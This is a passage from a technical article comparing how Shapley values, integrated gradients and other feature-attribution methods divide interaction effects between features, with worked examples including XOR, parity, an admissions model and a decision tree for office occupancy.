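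The properties that define the Shapley value allow only this division. Sarpong and Commey give a short proof that starts from the pure interaction of a set $T$, which is worth 1 if every member is present and 0 otherwise. Game theorists call this a unanimity game. Features outside $T$ never change the output, so the dummy property gives them zero. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal scores. Completeness requires those scores to sum to 1, so each member gets $1/|T|$. Every value function is a sum of unanimity games weighted by its dividends $m(T)$. By linearity, the scores for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the games' scores, so each feature's score is the sum of $m(T)/|T|$ over the sets $T$ that contain it. Averaging over orders produces the same formula.

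The intuition behind this argument is symmetry. In a pure interaction, the features have an effect only when all of them are present. Nothing in the value function justifies favouring one of them, so an unequal division must use other information, such as the model's slopes or a judgement about causes.

These properties suit cost-sharing problems. Suppose two farms each need a private drive, which costs 2 for the first farm and 1 for the second, and both need a bridge, which costs 4 and can be shared. The first farm alone would pay 6, the second alone would pay 5, and the two together would pay 7. This is the model $6x_1 + 5x_2 - 4x_1x_2$ from the table, where the negative interaction is the saving from building one bridge instead of two. The Shapley values are 4 and 3, so each farm pays for its own drive and half the bridge. Completeness is essential because the farms must pay the whole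 bill. Linearity is desirable too, since a farm should owe the same whether the builder sends one invoice or separate invoices for the drives and the bridge.

### Objections to the axioms

It is less obvious, however, why the explanation of a prediction should obey the same rules as the division of a bill. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values make sense for a linear model with independent features, where a feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. But they object that the linearity axiom has a natural justification only when the models are additive. They cite the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who described this axiom as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the dummy property.

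To show what linearity contributes, Kumar and colleagues construct a rule without it that gives zero to features with no effect and divides the total equally among the rest. For $100x_1 + x_2$ at $(1,1)$, both features score 50.5, which hides the difference between their effects. They concede that linearity seems necessary for meaningful scores in an additive model, but argue that Shapley values are as uninformative about non-additive models as this rule is about linear ones. That is true of a pure product but too strong for models that combine main effects with an interaction. In $2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$, the scores of 4 and 3 preserve the difference between the two main effects.

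A more reasonable alternative divides each interaction in proportion to the main effects. In the same model, $x_1$ would receive two thirds of the interaction, and the scores would be about 4.67 and 2.33. When the main effects are positive, this rule satisfies completeness, symmetry and the dummy property, so linearity is what excludes it. For a pure product, the rule is undefined because the main effects are all zero. The rule can also change a feature's score when that feature's own contributions stay the same. If the main effect of $x_2$ rises from 1 to 2, $x_1$ still adds 2 alone and 6 after $x_2$, yet its score falls from 4.67 to 4.

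Lundberg and Lee's third condition rules out such a fall, because $x_1$ contributes as much as before in every combination. Together with completeness and symmetry, this condition uniquely determines the Shapley value without assuming linearity. Critics who reject linearity must therefore also reject at least one of these three conditions.

Linearity is also useful outside additive models. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, each of which may contain interactions. Under linearity, the forest's scores are the averages of the trees' scores, which makes them convenient to compute and easy to interpret.

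Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that adding scores in this way can still produce poor rankings. They judge a ranking by adding the players one at a time, from the highest rank down, and summing the worth of the successive coalitions. In each of two four-player games, the ranking by Shapley value is the best possible, but in the sum of the two games it is the worst of all 24 rankings. A random search produced this example. Because the criterion tests rankings rather than shares, the result is not an argument against dividing costs equally, but it matters to users who keep the features with the highest scores.

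Li and colleagues drop both linearity and completeness. Their scores are the slopes of the additive formula closest to $v$ over all subsets, with a free constant and distance measures other than squared error. In their experiments, these scores show promise by the same ranking criterion. But they still divide a two-feature interaction as Shapley values do. For $2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$, the closest formula is $-1 + 4x_1 + 3x_2$, which misses each of the four outputs by 1, and its slopes are the Shapley values. The methods also treat interchangeable players equally, so the features in a pure product still get equal scores.

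Another objection is to symmetry itself. Kumar and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which beetles of one species grow longer wings at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. Lipton argued that people prefer the temperature as the explanation, because it is necessary for long wings and neither mutation is. For a beetle with one of the mutations, the outcome is the mathematical product of temperature and mutation, so each gets 1/2. If the beetle has both mutations, the temperature's Shapley value rises to 2/3 and each mutation's falls to 1/6. Shapley values thus reflect Lipton's preference only when the alternative cause is present, because they don't account for an absent mutation that could have had the same effect.

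### Leaving interactions out

Instead of adjusting the axioms, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, begin with scores for very simple models. They keep linearity, which they consider reasonable for any method, but not completeness or the dummy property. Their building blocks are functions that return 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. With two features between 0 and 1, the first feature's score for a box is zero if $x_1$ lies outside the box's range for that feature. Otherwise it is the length of the box's side along the second feature. Sums of small boxes can approximate any continuous model, and in the limit linearity gives

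$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\,dy.$$

Each feature's score is the average output with that feature fixed and the other spread evenly over its range. For $2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the scores are 4.5 and 4, which sum to 8.5, although the output is 7.

They argue against completeness because, together with linearity and the dummy property, it forces all sufficiently stable methods to produce similar scores. For smooth models, these scores stay close to each feature's slope times its change from the baseline, within a bound that grows with the number of features and the curvature of the model. But interactions are a form of curvature, so the bound is loose for the models in which their division matters, and it does not show that complete methods must divide interactions in the same way.

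The integral is a special case of partial dependence, an older method that plots the average prediction against one feature while the others vary as they do in the data. If $v$ averages absent features over the same data, the height of the curve at $x_i$ is $v(\{i\})$, the reference output plus the main effect. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu and Meyer, 2022) expresses partial dependence and Shapley values in terms of the same components. Partial dependence includes no interactions, while the Shapley value adds each interaction that involves the feature, divided by the number of features in that interaction.

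A feature's partial dependence and its Shapley value can differ considerably. If the features in $2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ are independent with a mean of zero, the partial dependence on $x_1$ is $2x_1$ and the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $2x_1 + 2x_1x_2$. At $x_1 = 1$, the partial dependence is 2 whatever the value of $x_2$, while the Shapley value is 2, 4 or 6 when $x_2$ is 0, 1 or 2. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) treats both as incomplete because partial dependence gives no insight into the interaction and the Shapley value contains only a reduced share of it. The paper recommends estimating all the components separately.

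Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, order per-feature attributions by how much of the interactions they include. A pure effect is the change from adding a feature when all others are absent, and a full effect is the change when all others are present. The Shapley value is a partial effect, between the two. For the running model at $(1,1)$, with zeros as the baseline, the pure effects are 2 and 1, the Shapley values are 4 and 3, and the full effects are 6 and 5. These sum to 3, 7 and 11 because the interaction of 4 is counted zero times, once and twice, respectively.

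Because Shapley values fold interactions into each feature's score, that score also depends on the other features. A plot of a feature's scores against its own values for many inputs therefore typically shows points scattered around a curve. Bordt and von Luxburg examined the scores for age in a model that predicts a person's income from ten features by comparing that person with similar people. As they gave separate scores to pairs of features, then to groups of up to four and finally to groups of any size, the scatter shrank until age's own score depended on age alone. They also trained a model without interactions on travel data, and its ordinary Shapley values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

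Averaging the Shapley values at each value of a feature also turns the scatter into a curve, but it can remove the interaction. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on a function that included the term $x_1x_2$, with both features spread evenly between $-1$ and 1. Each individual Shapley value for $x_1$ or $x_2$ contains half of this product. At any fixed value of one feature, that half averages to zero over the other feature, so the averaged curves for both features looked no different from their main effects.

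## How integrated gradients and simpler rules divide an interaction

Integrated gradients divide a simple product equally, just as Shapley values do. Take $f = x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zeros. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is the current value of $x_2$, which is $\alpha x_2$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from baseline to input. Averaging this slope over the line and multiplying by the distance $x_1$ has moved gives

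$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = x_1\int_0^1 \alpha x_2\,d\alpha = \tfrac12 x_1x_2.$$

The second feature gets the other half. The two methods divide the interaction differently when the features are raised to different powers in the product, because integrated gradients depend on how the output grows between the baseline and the input.

### Products of powers

Consider a product $f = x_1^{m_1}x_2^{m_2}\cdots x_d^{m_d}$ with a baseline of zeros, and let $M$ be the sum of the exponents. The slope with respect to $x_i$ at the input is $m_i f(x)/x_i$. It is a product of $M-1$ factors, each of which shrinks by $\alpha$ at the point $\alpha x$ on the line, so

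$$\mathrm{IG}_i = x_i\cdot\frac{m_i f(x)}{x_i}\int_0^1 \alpha^{M-1}\,d\alpha = \frac{m_i}{M}\,f(x).$$

Each feature's share is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents, which gives the shares of $100/101$ and $1/101$ for $(x_1)^{100}x_2$. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) uses the example $x_1^2x_2x_3^2$, where the shares are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, while Shapley values give each feature a third. The exponent $m_i$ measures how sensitive the product is to $x_i$, because raising $x_i$ by a very small percentage raises the product by $m_i$ times that percentage.

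The rule extends to other smooth models because a model's Taylor series around the baseline is a sum of such products in the changes $x_i - x'_i$. Integrated gradients are linear, so they apply the exponent rule to each term. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that integrated gradients are the only linear method that follows this rule on products and gives the Taylor approximations scores that converge to the model's own. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, which have kinks, but smooth networks can approximate them as closely as one likes.

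One interaction can contain several terms with different exponents. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, where the output is 216. The main effects are 125 and 1, and the interaction of 90 consists of $3x_1^2x_2 = 75$ and $3x_1x_2^2 = 15$. Integrated gradients give $x_1$ 50 of the 75 and 5 of the 15, and give $x_2$ the remaining 25 and 10. Adding these shares of 55 and 35 to the main effects gives total scores of 180 and 36. The Shapley values are 170 and 46. At $(1,1)$ the two interaction terms are equal, and integrated gradients divide the interaction equally.

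### When the two methods agree

The two methods agree for every input and baseline if and only if the model is a multilinear function plus functions of single features. In a multilinear function, no term contains a feature to a power above one, so the condition allows $x_1x_2 + x_3^2$ but not $x_1^2x_2$. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) proved this for the corresponding methods in economics, before integrated gradients was used in machine learning.

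Outside this class, integrated gradients and the Shapley value can still agree for some baselines and inputs. For $x_1^2x_2^2$ with a baseline of zeros, both give the two features equal shares. But from a baseline of $(1,0)$ to an input of $(2,1)$, the first feature's score is 7/6 under integrated gradients and 3/2 under the Shapley value.

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove by direct calculation that the methods agree on products of first powers, whatever the baseline. One can also see this by thinking of the features as arriving at random times:

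1. In a multilinear function, the slope with respect to $x_i$ does not depend on $x_i$. Multiplying the slope by the feature's total change therefore gives its marginal contribution.
2. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, every other feature has a value between its baseline and input values. Because the function is linear in each feature, the slope there equals the average slope over hybrids in which each other feature is present with probability $\alpha$.
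3. Averaging over all $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is the same as letting each feature arrive at a random moment between 0 and 1. This puts the features in a random order, and the average marginal contribution over random orders is the Shapley value.

For $2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, both methods therefore return 4 and 3. The other models with Shapley values of 4 and 3 in the previous section's table are also multilinear, so integrated gradients gives all of them the same attributions.

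Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree because they follow different routes from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and Najmi picture a box with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. Shapley values average over routes along the edges, while integrated gradients follow the diagonal. Dividing each feature's change into $m$ equal steps and treating every step as a separate player in the Shapley calculation gives a method between the two. For $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the score of $x_1$ is then $(4m-1)/(6m)$, which is 1/2 with one step, 7/12 with two and 0.65 with ten. As $m$ grows, it approaches the integrated gradients score of 2/3.

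Integrated gradients and single-baseline Shapley values can disagree slightly on a trained network, even when the interaction is a simple product. Feng and colleagues fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated data points from a function that included $x_1x_2$. The two methods give $x_1$ the same attribution in the true function, but their attributions differed in the fitted networks, which only approximate the product. The differences were not very large in these limited simulations. Feng and colleagues recommend single-baseline Shapley values because they apply more widely than integrated gradients, which do not work on tree models.

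### The minimum of two features

Integrated gradients and Shapley values give different scores for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1,2)$ with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients follows the line $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$, where the first feature is smaller. The output therefore has a slope of 1 with respect to $x_1$ and 0 with respect to $x_2$, and the scores are $(1,0)$. But the output is zero if either feature is at its baseline, so the whole output is an interaction, and the Shapley values split it equally as $(1/2,1/2)$.

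Sundararajan and colleagues give a nearly identical example when they introduce integrated gradients, and say that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi return to the example with an input of $(5,1)$. They report Shapley values of 2.5 and $-1.5$, which do not follow from their definition. The correct values are again 1/2 each.

The scores $(1,0)$ accurately describe small changes. Raising $x_2$ from 2 to 3 does nothing, while raising $x_1$ slightly raises the output by the same amount. But the scores are misleading about removal, because returning $x_2$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 even though $x_2$ has a score of zero. The model $f = x_1$, which does not use $x_2$, has the same integrated gradients scores at this input.

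These scores can also change abruptly. At $(1, 1.01)$ they are $(1,0)$, but at $(1, 0.99)$ they are $(0, 0.99)$, even though the output falls by only 0.01. The Shapley values change from 0.5 to 0.495 each. At $(1,1)$, integrated gradients are undefined because the line runs along the kink where the two features are equal, a problem that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out for the maximum of two features. Such functions are easy to build from ReLUs, for example $\min(x_1,x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$.

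### A gate with a movable threshold

A conditional gate shows more precisely what integrated gradients measure. Take the gate "$x_1$ if $x_2$ exceeds $c$", with $c$ between 0 and 1, at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros. To obtain usable gradients, replace the jump with a short, straight ramp centred on $c$:

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1\,s(x_2),$$

where $s$ rises from 0 to 1 on the ramp. Both features equal $\alpha$ on the line from baseline to input, so

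$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1-c, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 \alpha\,s'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = c.$$

The first feature, $x_1$, receives credit only after $x_2$ has crossed the threshold, over the remaining distance of $1-c$. At the crossing, the output rises from 0 to the value of $x_1$, which is about $c$, and this rise is credited to $x_2$. The width of the ramp does not affect the scores as long as the ramp fits between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.1, $x_1$ scores 0.9 and $x_2$ scores 0.1, and a threshold of 0.9 reverses these scores. The Shapley values are 1/2 each in both cases.

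A program that ignored the jump in the unsmoothed gate would return scores of $1-c$ and 0, whose sum is less than the output by $c$. A very steep ramp causes a similar problem. If the ramp is 0.001 wide and the program samples 100 evenly spaced points on the line, usually no point lands on the ramp and $x_2$ gets zero. If one does, $x_2$ gets about $10c$. Checking whether the scores sum to the output reveals either error.

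All these gates equal the product $x_1x_2$ at the four corners, so they have the same Shapley values. Their integrated gradients scores differ only because the gates behave differently between the baseline and the input.

### Information or artefact

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn count this dependence as an advantage, since equal shares ignore the form of an interaction. Different sets of axioms lead to different methods, and they think the choice should depend on the purpose, so they do not claim that integrated gradients are always best.

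The gate supports part of their argument, since the scores do depend on a real property of the model, the location of its threshold. But the scores reflect that location relative to the baseline and the input, which can produce odd comparisons. Suppose a medical model uses a blood marker only in patients over 50, and the baseline is a 20-year-old with a marker of 0. For a 60-year-old with a marker of 1, the threshold lies three quarters of the way from baseline to input, so age scores 0.75 and the marker 0.25. For an 80-year-old with the same marker, the threshold lies halfway, so each feature scores 0.5. The older patient has the same prediction but a lower score for age.

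This violates what Sundararajan and Najmi call demand monotonicity, which requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it should not lower its score. They show that, given linearity, symmetry and some other standard requirements, only Shapley values with a single baseline have this property. If demand monotonicity is replaced with proportionality, only integrated gradients meets the requirements. Proportionality means that when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the features' values. For the cube at $(5,1)$, the integrated gradients scores of 180 and 36 have this property, but the Shapley values of 170 and 46 do not. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

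A stronger objection to integrated gradients is that recoding a feature can change its score even when every prediction stays the same. If $u = x_1^2$ replaces $x_1$ in $x_1^2x_2$, the model becomes $ux_2$, and with a baseline of zeros the shares change from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1/2 each. Shapley values do not change, because the outputs on the hybrids are the same. A change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, affects neither method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this property, along with equal treatment of interchangeable features, to single out integrated gradients among methods that follow one path without reversing any feature.

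For yes-or-no features, the points between the baseline and the input may be meaningless. If $x_1$ records whether a patient smokes, the models $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ make the same prediction for every possible patient, so no training data could distinguish them. Yet integrated gradients gives different feature scores for the two models at $(1,1)$. The difference here is an artefact of how each formula behaves when $x_1$ is between 0 and 1.

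Shapley values have a related weakness, because the hybrids they require may also be unlike any real input. Sundararajan and Najmi note that the line from a black image to a photograph passes through darker copies of the photograph, while hybrids mix black pixels with unchanged ones. The darker copies are arguably more realistic. Integrated gradients are therefore most informative when intermediate values are plausible inputs and the features have a natural scale, as prices and doses do.

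Even then, one cannot work backwards from the scores to the interaction. At $(1,1)$, the scores are 1/2 each for the product $x_1x_2$, for the gate with a threshold of 1/2 and for the purely additive model $\tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac12x_2$. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, explain this by applying integrated gradients twice. They treat each feature's score as a function of the input and divide that function among the features again. The resulting second-order scores for the product and the additive model are

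$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \\[2pt] \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 \\[2pt] 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each ordinary score is the sum of a row and equals 1/2 in both models. The off-diagonal entries show the interaction, but summing each row hides them. Butler and colleagues conclude that users cannot detect an interaction from first-order scores alone.

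### Counting an interaction more than once

Two simpler methods count the product $x_1x_2$ twice instead of dividing it between the features. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the slope at the input. Single-feature removal, also called occlusion, returns one feature to its baseline and records the drop in output. For $x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zeros, the slope with respect to each feature is the other feature's value, so gradient times input gives $x_1x_2$ to both. Removing either feature makes the output zero, so removal also gives the full product to both. Each method's scores therefore sum to twice the output.

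In larger interactions, removal counts the joint effect once for every member. Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a model that recognises a study room:

$$f = 3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}.$$

With all three objects present, the output is 5. Removing only the book lowers it by 5, and removing only the desk or only the lamp lowers it by 2, so the removal scores sum to 9. The Shapley values are $3\tfrac23$ for the book and $\tfrac23$ each for the desk and the lamp.

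Gradient times input is more sensitive to powers than integrated gradients are. For a product of powers, it gives each feature a score equal to its exponent times the whole output, while integrated gradients divide that score by the sum of the exponents. For $(x_1)^{100}x_2$, the scores from gradient times input sum to 101 times the output. At a plateau, gradient times input can instead give a feature too little credit. The gate is flat with respect to $x_2$ at $(1,1)$, so $x_2$ gets a score of zero even though it controls the gate.

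In each case below, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the output is 1, which comes entirely from the interaction. Each cell gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

| Model and input | Shapley values | Integrated gradients | Gradient times input | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $x_1^2x_2$ at $(1,1)$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,2)$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
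| Smoothed gate, $c = 1/4$, at $(1,1)$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, 1/4 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Sun and Sundararajan show how double counting could distort a business decision. A firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Multiplying each factor's change by the slope at the final values assigns 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These sum to 130.5, but spending rose by 86. Resetting one factor at a time to its initial value gives the same three numbers, because spending is linear in each factor. Shapley values and integrated gradients both give about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which do sum to 86. If the firm used the first set of numbers to blame departments for the increase, it would blame them for 44.5 more than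 the actual increase.

Each removal score correctly measures the effect of changing one feature alone. If only the exchange rate had stayed at its old level, spending would have been 30 lower. Adding the scores together or reading them as shares is a mistake, and rescaling them does not turn them into Shapley values. For $2x_1 + x_2 + 4x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, removal gives 6 and 5. Scaling these down to match the output of 7 gives about 3.8 and 3.2, while the Shapley values are 4 and 3, because rescaling shrinks the main effects along with the interaction.

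### Fourteen methods compared

Deng and colleagues extend this kind of comparison to fourteen methods. They expand the model in a Taylor series around the baseline and sort the terms by the features they contain. The terms that contain exactly the features in $S$ sum to the dividend $m(S)$. They then write each method's score as a weighted sum of main effects and interactions, and the weights show how the method treats each interaction.

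Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines, and prediction difference averages the effect of removal over many replacement values. Occlusion-patch removes a block of pixels and assigns the full drop in the prediction to every pixel in the block. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the prediction back through a network's layers. Its $\epsilon$ version uses one rule for all inputs to a layer, while its $\alpha\beta$ version has separate rules for positive and negative contributions. Deep Taylor is the special case of LRP-$\alpha\beta$ that gives nothing to negative contributions. Grad-CAM scores regions of an image using gradients at an inner layer. The RevealCancel version of DeepLIFT separates positive and negative contributions, while the Rescale version does not. Deep SHAP applies Shapley values layer by layer.

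| Methods | How they treat an interaction | Times counted in total |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, Deep SHAP | Equal shares for the members | Once |
| Integrated gradients, expected gradients, DeepLIFT Rescale | Each term divided by exponents | Once |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | Divided by exponents within the positive and negative groups; each group gets half of a mixed interaction | Once |
| LRP-$\alpha\beta$, Deep Taylor | Divided, but partly among features that are not members | Once, if $\alpha + \beta = 1$ |
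| Removal, prediction difference | The whole interaction to every member | Once per member |
| Occlusion-patch | The whole interaction to every pixel in each patch it touches | Once per pixel in those patches |
| Gradient times input, LRP-$\epsilon$, Grad-CAM | No division; only a first-order term | Varies |

Deng and colleagues say that the three methods in the last row use only first-order effects and allocate those effects completely. But their proof for gradient times input expands the model around the input instead of the baseline, and the slope at the input already includes the influence of the other features at their current values. Gradient times input therefore includes interactions even though it uses only a first-order term, and it counts $x_1x_2$ twice.

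For the methods that pass scores backwards, most of the results hold for one layer at a time, and combining layers can change the shares. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a network that computes $x_1x_2x_3$ by multiplying $x_1$ by $x_2$ and then the result by $x_3$. At an input of ones with a baseline of zeros, Deep SHAP gives half the output to $x_3$ and half to the intermediate product, which it then divides equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The scores are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both networks compute the same function, whose Shapley values are 1/3 each. Sundararajan and colleagues object to DeepLIFT and LRP because these methods can also give different scores to two networks with identical outputs.

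Deng and colleagues also tested their formulas for seven of the methods on models trained to recognise handwritten digits. Using only first- and second-order terms, they reproduced the actual scores to within 0.16 per cent for quadratic models and 2.7 per cent for a small neural network. But they created the baselines by adding random noise to the input, so the test doesn't show how well these terms would work over the full distance from a black image to a digit.

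Six of the fourteen methods, those in the first three rows of the table, meet all three of Deng and colleagues' criteria for a faithful division: covering nearly all of the model's effects, giving nothing to unrelated features and allocating each effect exactly once. The criteria do not determine whether shares should be equal or follow the exponents. For images, Deng and colleagues suggest that Shapley values may be more suitable, because integrated gradients tend to give more of an interaction to pixels with larger values, such as white ones. The exponent rule gives a bright pixel and a dim one equal shares of $x_1x_2$, so it does not cause this bias by itself. The bias can arise when an interaction mixes several terms, as in $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, where the larger feature gets 55 of the interaction's total of 90.

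## How effects of opposite sign cancel

Shapley values and integrated gradients both add a feature's main effect to its shares of interactions. When these parts have opposite signs, they offset each other, so a feature with large effects can receive a score near zero. With two features, the Shapley value of $x_1$ is $m(\{1\}) + \tfrac12 m(\{1,2\})$, which is zero whenever the interaction is minus twice the main effect. In that case, switching $x_1$ on changes the output by $m(\{1\})$ when $x_2$ is absent and by $-m(\{1\})$ when $x_2$ is present.

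### XOR and parity

XOR meets this condition at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Each feature has a main effect of 1 and gets half of the $-2$ interaction, so both features score zero. Integrated gradients on the formula $x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$ give the same result. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line from the baseline to the input, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $1 - 2\alpha$, so the first half of the line contributes $+1/4$ and the second half $-1/4$.

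A model that always returns 0 gets the same scores. Removal and gradient times input instead assign $-1$ to each XOR feature, so they at least show that both features matter at this input.

A feature that the model ignores always scores zero under both methods, but a feature that scores zero may still affect the output, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance*. They present this as a limit on what one can infer from a zero, and do not claim that cancellation is common. They know of no work that establishes how often it happens with causal Shapley values, a variant that models interventions on the features.

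Three-way parity extends XOR to three features. It returns 1 if an odd number of them are on, and 0 otherwise. At $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros, each single feature has a dividend of 1, each pair has $-2$ and the trio has 4. Every feature belongs to two pairs and the trio, so its score is

$$1 + 2\cdot\frac{-2}{2} + \frac{4}{3} = \frac13.$$

The additive model $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)/3$ has the same scores as parity. Removing a feature lowers the additive model's output by 1/3 but lowers parity's output from 1 to 0.

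For parity on $d$ features, a set of $s$ features has a dividend of $(-2)^{s-1}$. Adding features one at a time alternately raises and lowers the output by 1, so each feature's score is $1/d$ if $d$ is odd and 0 if $d$ is even. With ten features, the absolute values of the 1,023 dividends sum to 29,524, but every score is zero.

The signs alternate even when the outputs are not exactly 0 and 1. *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs* proves this for any polynomial in yes-or-no variables, with no powers above one, whose sign depends on whether the number of active variables is odd or even. Such a polynomial must contain every possible term, and the signs of its terms must alternate as the number of variables in them increases. So if a classifier's raw score is positive exactly when an odd number of features are on, each feature's attribution mixes positive and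 negative parts, although they need not cancel completely.

### Gender in an admissions model

In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar and colleagues imagine a model that decides university admissions from gender $g$ and department $d$ alone:

$$f(g,d) = g + d - 2gd.$$

Here $g$ is $-1$ for men and 1 for women, and the two departments have $d = 1$ and $d = -1$. The model admits an applicant if the output is positive, which happens only when $g$ and $d$ have different signs. The department with $d = 1$ therefore admits only men, and the other admits only women.

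Kumar and colleagues explain the rejection of a woman who applied to the first department, where $f(1,1) = 0$. If each feature averages zero over the background distribution and the two are independent, the reference output is also zero. Her gender and her department each have a main effect of 1, their interaction is $-2$, and both features' scores are zero. If she had been a man, the output would have been 2 and the model would have admitted her.

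The same calculation for any applicant gives a score of $g(1-d)$ for gender and $d(1-g)$ for department:

| Applicant | Output | Decision | Score for gender | Score for department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, $d = 1$ | 0 | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Man, $d = 1$ | 2 | Admit | 0 | 2 |
| Woman, $d = -1$ | 2 | Admit | 2 | 0 |
| Man, $d = -1$ | $-4$ | Reject | $-2$ | $-2$ |

Gender scores zero for everyone who applies to the first department, although it alone decides who gets in. The difference of 2 between the man's output and the woman's appears in their department scores, even though both applied to the same department. An auditor who looked only at the gender scores for this department would find no sign of discrimination.

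### Light and time of day in a trained model

Kumar and colleagues also found cancellation in a model trained on real data. They fitted a decision tree with at most three levels of splits to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office was occupied. The tree was very accurate, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.991, where 1 means that every occupied case ranks above every unoccupied one. For a light level of 320 at hour 10, the value function, with absent features averaged over background data, is:

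| | Hour absent | Hour = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Light absent | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Light = 320 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

By itself, the light level raises the predicted probability of occupancy by 0.16. Once the hour is known, the same light level lowers it by 0.24. The Shapley value is the average of these two effects, $(0.16 - 0.24)/2 = -0.04$.

At hour 10, light accounts for the whole drop from 0.25 to 0.01, but a reader who saw only its score of $-0.04$ would probably conclude that light hardly mattered. The hour scores $-0.19$, mainly because it receives half of the $-0.40$ interaction; the hour alone changes the prediction by only 0.01. Kumar and colleagues report a cluster of such cases, in which light's score is close to zero because a positive and a negative effect offset each other. One tree with two features doesn't show how often this happens elsewhere, but it shows that cancellation can occur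 without a contrived formula or a poorly fitted model.

### Redundancy and saturation

A negative interaction can also lower a feature's score without reversing the feature's effect. *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games* (Chang, Lee and Choi, 2025) describes two common sources of negative interactions. Features can be redundant, so one adds little once another is present, or the output can saturate, so further evidence can raise it only slightly.

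Their example of redundancy has eight features, each either 0 or 1:

$$f = \max(x_1, x_2, x_3, 4x_4) + \max(6x_5, 6x_6, 6x_7, 7x_8).$$

With all features on and a baseline of zeros, $x_8$ contributes the largest value, 7, and $x_4$ contributes 4, but their Shapley values are in the reverse order, $10/4$ for $x_8$ and $13/4$ for $x_4$. Dividing each maximum into layers shows why. All four features in the second maximum can supply the first 6 units, so each is credited with 1.5. Only $x_8$ can supply the seventh unit, which brings its score to 2.5. In the first maximum, the four features share only the first unit, at 0.25 each, and $x_4$ alone supplies the other three, which brings its score to 3.25.

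For saturation, Chang and colleagues use the sigmoid $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1:

$$f = 10\,\sigma(7x_1 + 6x_2) + 10\,\sigma(2x_3 + 0.1x_4).$$

Alone, $x_1$ raises the output by 4.99 and $x_3$ raises it by 3.81. But $x_2$ can also bring the first sigmoid close to its maximum, and $x_1$ then adds almost nothing. The interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ is about $-4.97$, compared with $-0.15$ between $x_3$ and $x_4$. This reverses the order of the two features, so $x_1$ scores 2.51 and $x_3$ scores 3.73. Integrated gradients also reverses it, with scores of 2.69 and 3.72. Chang and colleagues expect similar effects in neural networks, many of which contain maximum operations and functions that level off.

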